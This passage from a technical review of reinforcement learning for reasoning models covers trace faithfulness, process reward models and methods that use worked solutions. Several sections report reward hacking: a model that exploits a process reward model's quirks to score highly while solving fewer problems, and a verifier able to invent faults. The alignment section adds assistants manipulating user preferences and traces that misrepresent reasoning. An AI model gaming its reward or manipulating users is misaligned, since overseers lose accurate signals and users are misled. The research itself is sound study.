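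On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model didn't seem to need its trace. A model trained to answer immediately finished about 5 points ahead of the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason finished 18 points ahead.

Fine-tuning the model on a few worked examples before RLVR repaired much of the damage. The researchers tried this on eight of the worst tasks, using traces by OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers.

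| Traces used for SFT | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30 per cent without SFT to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. Adding either measure to the reward also generally improved both measures, without needing traces from another model, and left accuracy about the same. The model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gain remained when the researchers removed such copies.

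These results matter to anyone who checks a model by reading its trace, such as a doctor reviewing a diagnosis or a developer looking for signs of misbehaviour. Benchmark accuracy does not reveal a trace's causal importance or its sufficiency. If causal importance is near zero, a flawless trace is no evidence that the model reached its answer soundly, and correcting an error in the trace might not change the answer. If sufficiency is low, the trace gives the reader too little to check.

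### What does reinforcement learning add?

Lucky answers also complicate a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the trained models' traces. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They found that distillation, by contrast, can add new ways of reasoning.

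Wen and colleagues replied that more attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. A program that picked AIME answers at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, so with 1,024 attempts at each problem it would "solve" about 64 per cent of them. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning.

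They used both measures to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH and another school competition, because the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

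An 8-billion-parameter model judged the traces in this comparison. Over 1,024 attempts, wrongly accepting even a few traces could make a problem look solved, just as lucky answers do. Wen and colleagues therefore had the model assess each trace several times, and the gap remained when they counted only traces that passed every assessment. They also checked some difficult cases by hand, but they compared only one main pair of models. Mang and colleagues found that trained models get lucky answers too: their answer-trained model scored 31 points lower when its reasoning had to be sound.

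Wen and colleagues also cite a model that outperformed its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

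Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internals of 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from one RLVR run. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 per cent in the first version to 61.3 per cent in the last. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, so coverage didn't narrow, though the difference was only three problems out of 128.

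They then planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to detect whether a mistake had occurred. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added 3, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on all 13 versions, with no clear trend, and the pattern was the same for two other kinds of mistake. Another probe, trained to tell early versions from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps.

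Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed how the model chose its output but not its internal representation of errors. This supports Yue and colleagues' view, but only for arithmetic mistakes in one small model whose accuracy barely improved. A probe can show that information about an error is present, but not whether the model uses it, and training could change how the model uses the information without changing the information itself. Also, the earliest version Bangera and Gupta examined had already had 200 steps of RLVR, whereas Wen and colleagues saw sound reasoning on the AIME improve within the first 20.

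## What does grading each step add?

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a trace, while a rubric grades the solution as a whole. In 2026, researchers mostly use step scores to supplement the answer check. PRMs had looked like an obvious next stage for reasoning models in 2023, but by 2025 DeepSeek had trained R1 without one.

### Building a process reward model

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model. Developers collect solutions, split them into steps and obtain a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues used PRM800K, their set of about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 trial questions.

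The researchers retrained the PRM repeatedly during the project and mostly showed labellers the wrong-answer solutions that the latest version rated highest. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, selecting solutions in a similar way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The PRM learns to predict a label after the last token of each step, so it can score a whole solution in one pass. An outcome reward model (ORM) works in much the same way, but its labels come from the answer key. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to sample solutions to questions with known answers and label each one by whether its final answer matches. An answer-only dataset is therefore enough to train an ORM.

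To rank solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct, but developers can also take the minimum. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.98, and another has 30. The products are 0.82 and 0.55, while the minimum is 0.98 for both, so multiplying favours short solutions. If one of the ten steps scores 0.30 instead, the product falls to 0.25 and the minimum to 0.30. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' main test, where the top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems using the product and 77.6 per cent using the minimum.

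The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection: a model writes N solutions and the software keeps the one the PRM scores highest. In a weighted vote, the software adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In guided search, it scores unfinished solutions, drops the weak ones and continues the rest. The score can also tell a model when not to answer. Uesato and colleagues let one model skip the 30 per cent of questions on which its best solution scored lowest, and its error rate on the rest fell to 2.7 per cent, from 14.1 per cent on all questions. The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. This is the riskiest use because it trains the model to raise the score.

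### Step labels from an answer key

People label steps slowly, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that used Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces an exact calculation with random samples. To label step $t$, a model continues the solution from that point $K$ times, and a program checks the final answers:

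$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. Some projects keep this share as the label, while others convert it to a yes or no. The method needs only a question and its answer, so it can produce step labels from an answer-only dataset.

The resulting label measures a step's utility, meaning how likely the model is to reach the right answer from it, rather than the step's validity. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe the quantity behind the label as a value function, the average reward a model can expect from completing a partial response. The invalid step of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 would therefore get a label close to 1, while a valid step can get a low label if it leads to a calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

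The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake, which gives the mistaken step a high label. Small samples add noise. If a step's true chance of success is one half, eight continuations will produce a label of 0.25 or less about one time in seven.

In guided search, scoring how likely a partial solution is to reach the right answer may be more useful than scoring whether its steps are valid. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a scorer trained to judge complete solutions can overlook where an unfinished one is heading. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers in a search that kept the four best partial solutions at each step. The search answered 75.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems correctly with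 the scorer trained on final answers, and 59.8 per cent with the one trained on human step labels. However, the researchers' standard training set contained only a fifth of PRM800K.

Step labels were more useful for finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests how well models locate errors in solutions, Gan and colleagues' own scorer reached 56.2 per cent when trained on final answers alone, 58.3 per cent on step labels alone and 65.8 per cent on both.

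Small errors in the scorer can also accumulate during guided search. In a toy problem from Rohatgi and colleagues, acceptable text can contain only the letters *a* and *b*, which should be equally common, but the scorer overrates any text ending in *a* by 10 per cent. The search therefore picks *a* 52.4 per cent of the time. Over 100 letters, this adds about two extra *a*'s, which is hard to notice because chance alone often adds five. Over 10,000 letters it adds about 240, nearly five standard deviations. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a search that sometimes erases text and tries again, and prove that this prevents a broad class of errors from growing with length. Uesato and colleagues had seen a practical sign of the problem in 2022, when choosing the best candidate after every step produced slightly more wrong answers than ranking finished solutions.

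### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They trained some versions of the model with SFT on GSM8K's worked solutions. Other versions started from five worked examples in the prompt and went through several rounds of generating 96 solutions to each problem and training on those with correct answers.

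People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
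| Rewards for correct answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from an ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

A model rewarded for correct answers gave almost as few wrong answers as one trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, although it used at most four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But its reasoning was much worse. In one solution with the right answer, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

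The paper's best-known result is that reasoning errors among correct answers fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. This drop does not measure the effect of step labels, because the 14.0 per cent comes from earlier research on a different model and the 3.4 per cent from a version whose reward model was trained on final answers. The corresponding version with a reward model trained on step labels had an error rate of 3.8 per cent, but human raters disagreed too often for this difference to be meaningful. Most of the improvement came from combining worked solutions with a reward model of either kind.

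The ORM, a scorer trained on final answers, was surprisingly able to detect bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgements agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

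Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Their generator, fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems, while an ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choice was correct 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the ORM and 61.3 per cent for the majority vote.

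The PRM and ORM had trained on different solutions, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of step labels. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The large PRM supplied the first two, a label for each step and a single label for whether it accepted every step. The third was a single label from the answer key. Step labels worked best at every training set size, and the single label from the PRM clearly beat the one from the answer key. Part of a PRM's advantage therefore comes from locating mistakes and part from rejecting false positives.

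Lightman and colleagues think that locating mistakes matters most on hard problems, because most attempts at them fail and a label that only marks another attempt as failed adds little. They also suggest that their results are compatible with Uesato and colleagues' because a few step labels can be about as useful as many outcome labels, and step labels become more useful than outcome labels as their number grows.

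Lightman and colleagues didn't train the generator by reinforcement learning, so their result applies only to choosing between finished solutions. The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The chance that both bags end up as they began is 1/3, because two of the six balls then in Bob's bag are the colour Alice moved. The PRM accepted a solution that counted only one of those two balls and got 1/6. An error like this leads to an occasional wrong answer in best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning the model can learn to write more solutions that exploit it.

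### Why step rewards lost ground

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up, for three reasons given in the R1 paper. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the scorer to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek's researchers still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They published no measurements of these attempts.

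*VeriGate* reports results from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with the product of a process reward model's (PRM's) step scores as the only reward. The model then solved 31.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1 per cent after ordinary training with an answer check. On a set of hard problems, the PRM's scores rose rapidly during training while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In one example, the model's long, neatly numbered solution to a geometry problem contained a basic error.

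The model's reasoning could have improved in ways that an answer check doesn't detect. To test this, the researchers scored its solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. The first PRM gave an average score of 0.51 and the second gave 0.03, so the model had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the first PRM.

Not every model trained only on step scores collapsed. One with 7 billion parameters solved 92.0 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 92.3 per cent for the version trained with an answer check, so the step scores did little harm but brought no improvement.

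PRMs also tend to be less reliable on hard problems, where models most need guidance. The PRM in these experiments usually gave high scores to correct solutions to MATH problems and low scores to wrong ones. On the harder DAPO-MATH-17K set, it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

### Keeping the answer check in charge

Three methods from 2026 try to benefit from step scores without letting them override the answer check. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every rollout on a question fails. After one pass through DAPO-MATH-17K, every rollout still failed on 78 per cent of the questions for both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

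When the PRM is in use, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over all the rollouts on the question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two failed rollouts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. Their sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. The three steps of the better rollout get advantages of +1.97, +0.45 and −0.90, so training encourages its first two steps but not its last. A style that raised all of these sums by the same amount wouldn't change the advantages.

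The following table averages the paper's results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check with GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check with Dr. GRPO, a modified version | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when every rollout fails | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credits on every question | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

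Most of the gain came from restricting the PRM to failed groups, which raised the average for the product of step scores from 10.0 to 26.7. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20 per cent over GRPO, but this is an average of relative gains. The improvement is about 3 percentage points over GRPO, or 1.2 over the modified version of GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it is about 1.6 points.

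Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called PROGRS, which uses the PRM on every question. They add a score for each whole rollout to its usual advantage, but first adjust the scores of wrong rollouts:

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \text{mean score of the wrong rollouts} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

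In one PROGRS example, the model must maximise an expression in four variables. It assumes without justification that all four are equal and gets the wrong answer, but its argument is orderly and scores 0.736. The wrong rollouts on this question average 0.643, so the adjusted score is only 0.093. The PRM can still rank wrong rollouts against each other, but it can't raise the reward for wrong rollouts as a group. PROGRS also lowers the score of a rollout whose step scores jump up and down.

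With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 74.9 per cent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7 per cent for training on answers alone with twice as many rollouts. Without the adjustment for wrong rollouts, it solved 67.8 per cent, which was worse than training on answers alone. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS did better on MATH and two other tests, but a model trained on answers alone did better on both AIME exams and on the AMC, another school competition, where it led by 66 to 57 per cent. Comparing rollouts also understates the computation PROGRS needs, because the researchers left out running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on every rollout.

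Gan and colleagues changed the PRM itself. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, which makes sense for a tidy solution but is a poor fit for a trace that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Their scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and $\beta_t$, the chance that it repairs an earlier mistake. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

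$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95 before a doubtful step with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. That step lowers $p$ to 0.195. If the model then writes "wait, that's wrong" and fixes the mistake in a step with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, $p$ rises back to 0.91. A product or minimum of step scores would stay low for the rest of the trace.

This formula links every step to the end of the trace, so the scorer can also learn from solutions labeled only by whether the final answer is right. Gan and colleagues trained the scorer on one solution with step labels for every three with only a final-answer label. They then used it in reinforcement learning, but only for questions on which every rollout failed, as VeriGate does.

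| Training | Average of six tests (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 23.3 |
| Answer check only | 63.0 | 23.3 |
| With an ordinary PRM trained on human labels | 59.0 | 16.7 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3 | 31.1 |
| With Gan and colleagues' scorer | 65.4 | 38.9 |

An ordinary process reward model (PRM) eliminated the benefit of reinforcement learning, even though the reward came from the answer check whenever any rollout succeeded. The new scorer did best overall, but all of its advantage over the answer check came from the AIME, and its average on the other five tests was slightly lower. Because the AIME has so few problems, this evidence is promising but weak.

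### Rewarding steps that match a stored solution

Developers can also reward steps without a PRM if the dataset contains worked solutions. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared each calculation in a rollout with those in GSM8K's stored solution and rewarded the share that matched. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with different combinations of this reward and an answer check. In the table, accuracy is measured on the full test set, and the other two columns are based on traces for 45 questions.

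| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Share of valid traces | Average difference in length from the stored solution (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy but the worst traces. The model often repeated steps or contradicted itself before returning to the right calculation, probably because the reward compared individual calculations and didn't depend on whether they formed a coherent argument. Giving the final answer 10 per cent of the weight was associated with much better traces, and accuracy was less than three points lower. But when the final answer had 90 per cent of the weight, accuracy was 49.3 per cent, lower than with the answer check alone.

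According to the paper's abstract, step-only training produces more valid steps and traces closer in length to the stored solutions, but the results in the table suggest the opposite. Those results come from one training run per reward, and a validity of 0.22 represents only ten of 45 traces. The untrained model's accuracy isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers had it answer without writing any steps. The step reward also gives no credit for a valid calculation that the stored solution doesn't contain.

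### Grading proofs

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so its steps matter more. If the proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check them. Lean is a proof assistant that checks proofs written as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic reduces the current goal to simpler ones, and Lean reports an error if a tactic doesn't apply.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into rewards. Every tactic in a complete proof gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The method subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded from each reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic. If two of eight attempts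 succeed, the method adds 0.75 for tactics in complete proofs, −0.30 for tactics before the first error in failed ones, and −0.35 from the first error onwards.

STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs, had 64 attempts at each theorem. Training it on both the tactic rewards and the validity of the complete proof raised the share of miniF2F theorems it proved from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent. Training only on the validity of the complete proof added 1.2 points, and training only on the tactic rewards added 0.1. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, no trained version beat the original model's 19.1 per cent. A second model gained less than a point on each test.

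The gain on miniF2F may have little to do with knowing which step failed. In another run, Kim and Yun gave all tactics in a failed proof the same penalty, so the reward held no information about where the error was. The model still proved 58.7 per cent of the theorems with 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the full method (57.7 against 57.1 per cent). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving extra weight to the choice of tactic. On ProofNet, removing the location of the error from the reward lowered the score by about one point.

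Lean can establish that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may contribute nothing to the proof. Monte Carlo labels have the opposite limitation, because they can reward a step that tends to lead to the correct answer even if the step is invalid.

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. For these, DeepSeek trained a verifier, as it describes in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025):

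1. Experts graded proofs written by a model as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and then give the same grade as the experts.
3. A verifier could earn this reward by inventing faults that happened to justify the right grade. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and included its judgement in the reward.
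4. The verifier's grades became the reward for a model that wrote proofs. This model also had to assess its own work, and earned more if its assessment was accurate.
5. As the proofs improved, the researchers ran the verifier many times on the difficult ones and used the combined results as new training labels.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a large amount of computation per problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The verifier gives the whole argument a single grade, so the method rewards sound reasoning without scoring separate steps. It also addresses part of DeepSeek's earlier complaint about reward hacking, because DeepSeek keeps training the verifier on the proof writer's latest work. DeepSeek evidently found this worth the extra resources for proofs, where no simple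 answer check was available.

### The alignment argument

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI argued that process supervision, which rewards each step, also makes models safer because it directly trains them to reason in ways that people approve of and should make their traces easier to understand. Rewarding outcomes, by contrast, can reinforce any process that happens to produce a good result. Making a model safer sometimes worsens its performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because process supervision also improved accuracy.

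Uesato and colleagues also argue that grading each step gives an assistant less reason to manipulate its user. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could get a higher reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action when it happens, a later change in the user's preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. This only works if people can judge the actions, which may require expert knowledge.

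The experiments don't yet support the claim about safety. OpenAI's announcement describes training a model by rewarding correct steps, but only the PRM learned from the step labels, and the model that wrote the solutions never received those rewards. When other researchers trained models on step rewards alone, one learned to write tidy but wrong solutions and another produced fewer valid traces than before. A PRM's score is also only an estimate of human approval, and training can make the two diverge.

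Uesato and colleagues point out that mathematics is also a favourable case, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, bad behaviour may improve the measured outcome, which makes process supervision more valuable but harder to test with an answer key. A more general objection is that rewarding how a trace looks can make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

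## How can a worked solution guide reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions teaches it to imitate them, which can damage its own way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but the model learns nothing from a question if every rollout fails. Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to use a solution during training without making the model imitate it. The solution can give the model a starting point, serve as a reference for scoring its steps, or be given to a teacher that scores the model's own attempt.

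### Revealing part of the solution

A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time almost never solves it from scratch. If the prompt already contains the first 19 steps, the model succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, the developer can remove the 19th step from the prompt, then the 18th, and so on back to the first, so that the model has to find only one new step at each stage.

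Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, developed this idea into adaptive backtracking (AdaBack), which adjusts the head start separately for each problem:

1. Draw a percentage at random from the problem's current range, initially 0 to 100, and show the model that much of the solution.
2. Sample a group of rollouts that continue from there, and reward correct final answers.
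3. If the average reward is below a threshold, such as 0.5, make this percentage the lower limit of the range, so that the next draw reveals more.
4. Otherwise, make it the upper limit and reset the lower limit to zero, so that the next draw tends to reveal less.

For example, if two of eight rollouts succeed with 60 per cent of the solution showing, the next draw is between 60 and 100 per cent. If six of eight then succeed with 80 per cent showing, the following draw is between 0 and 80 per cent.

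The researchers tested AdaBack on a puzzle in which the model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair can be anything, but the second must be the parity of the first, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. Random guessing gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 attempts on average. After SFT on 1,024 examples, Llama 3.2 1B had learned the format but not the rule, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it never earned more than the small reward for correct format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in fewer than 700 updates. R3, an earlier method that cuts solutions at fixed points and trains on all the pieces together, had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 updates.

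The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. The table shows test accuracy for base models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B (%) | GSM8K, 3B (%) | MATH, 1B (%) | MATH, 3B (%) | DeepScaleR, 1B (%) | DeepScaleR, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.9 | 63.7 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 72.7 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
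| AdaBack | 39.2 | 73.3 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it also uses the solutions. AdaBack without SFT beat it by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar material. On a version of GSM8K rewritten in base 7, the 1B model scored 24.5 per cent with SFT and AdaBack, and 14.4 per cent with SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning. AdaBack didn't help when a model quickly learned to solve nearly all the training questions through ordinary reinforcement learning, as Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct did on MATH.

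### Problems the model never solves

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used partial solutions for problems that a stronger model could not solve. They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Many such problems have human-written solutions, so fine-tuning on those solutions seems the obvious remedy.

The researchers argue that human solutions are poor targets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a "type mismatch": the model solves hard problems through long traces, while a human solution is concise and correct but very hard to learn from. If SFT continues until the model fits these solutions closely, the model memorises them, and its attempts become too similar for reinforcement learning to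 find anything new. If SFT stops earlier, the model can't write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

Their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), uses the opening of the solution only as a prompt. For each problem, the researchers try openings of several lengths and keep the shortest one that leads the untrained model to at least one correct answer. If none does, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Reinforcement learning then uses equal numbers of problems with and without the opening and rewards only the final answer.

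| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt (%) | Hard problems, 16 attempts (%) | AIME 2025, 1 attempt (%) | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on openings completed by the model | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
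| Reinforcement learning, hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE, hard and 1,000 easier problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

HMMT is another school competition, usually harder than the AIME. SFT on full solutions lowered the AIME score by 14 points, which supports the researchers' warning. But ordinary reinforcement learning also made considerable progress on the hard problems, and POPE's lead with one attempt was only two points. The models trained on these problems, so the two competitions are a better test of general ability.

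POPE made the biggest difference when the training set included easier problems. Without the openings, adding 1,000 easier problems cut the success rate on hard ones from 13.6 to 2.2 per cent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which a model keeps improving on problems where it already earns rewards, and the resulting parameter changes slow its progress on the others. The openings let the model earn rewards on the hard problems too.

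The researchers think practice with an opening helps the model when the opening is missing because the model often restates or rechecks the early steps before continuing. This would teach it to succeed from positions it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating anything in the opening. As they predicted, it then did better on problems with the opening but worse on those without it.

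Showing a model more of a worked solution doesn't necessarily help it more. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* reports that showing the first quarter of every solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. The shortest useful openings worked best, and random ones generally came second.

### Rewarding steps that resemble an expert's

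A model can also learn from an expert's steps if the reward measures how closely it matches them. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each expert solution into numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. Only that step earns a reward, and its size depends on how much text it shares with the expert's version:

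$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the amount of matching text and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

Rewarding a model for matching an expert's steps provides a signal even when the model can't solve the whole problem, but the reward measures wording instead of validity. For example, the expert's step for simplifying 16/64 might be "Divide both by 16", and the reward might be twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both steps. The model would then get 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 for "Multiply both by 16", which is wrong, but only 2 × 1/7 = 0.29 for "Halve both numbers", which is a sound first step.

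The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with traces and tidy solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Scores in the last three columns are averages over 32 attempts per problem. The overall average also includes single-attempt scores on the same three competitions and a score on Minerva.

| Training | Overall average (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
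|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT on traces | 16.6 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| SFT on tidy solutions | 16.3 | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| RLVR | 24.5 | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| SFT on tidy solutions, then RLVR | 17.4 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| R3 | 26.6 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Supervised reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Supervised reinforcement learning, then RLVR | 28.3 | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 |

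The paper reports an overall average of 27.6 for supervised reinforcement learning, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9. The method's lead over RLVR is also uncertain, because much of it comes from single attempts at the AIME, which has few problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the method scored higher than RLVR on one competition and slightly lower on the other two. Supervised reinforcement learning followed by RLVR gave the best overall result.

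The contrast with SFT is much clearer. Both methods used the same solutions, but SFT lowered the average by eight points. SFT doesn't always cause such a large loss. s1.1, which also learned from about 1,000 traces, improved on both AIME exams in Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns.

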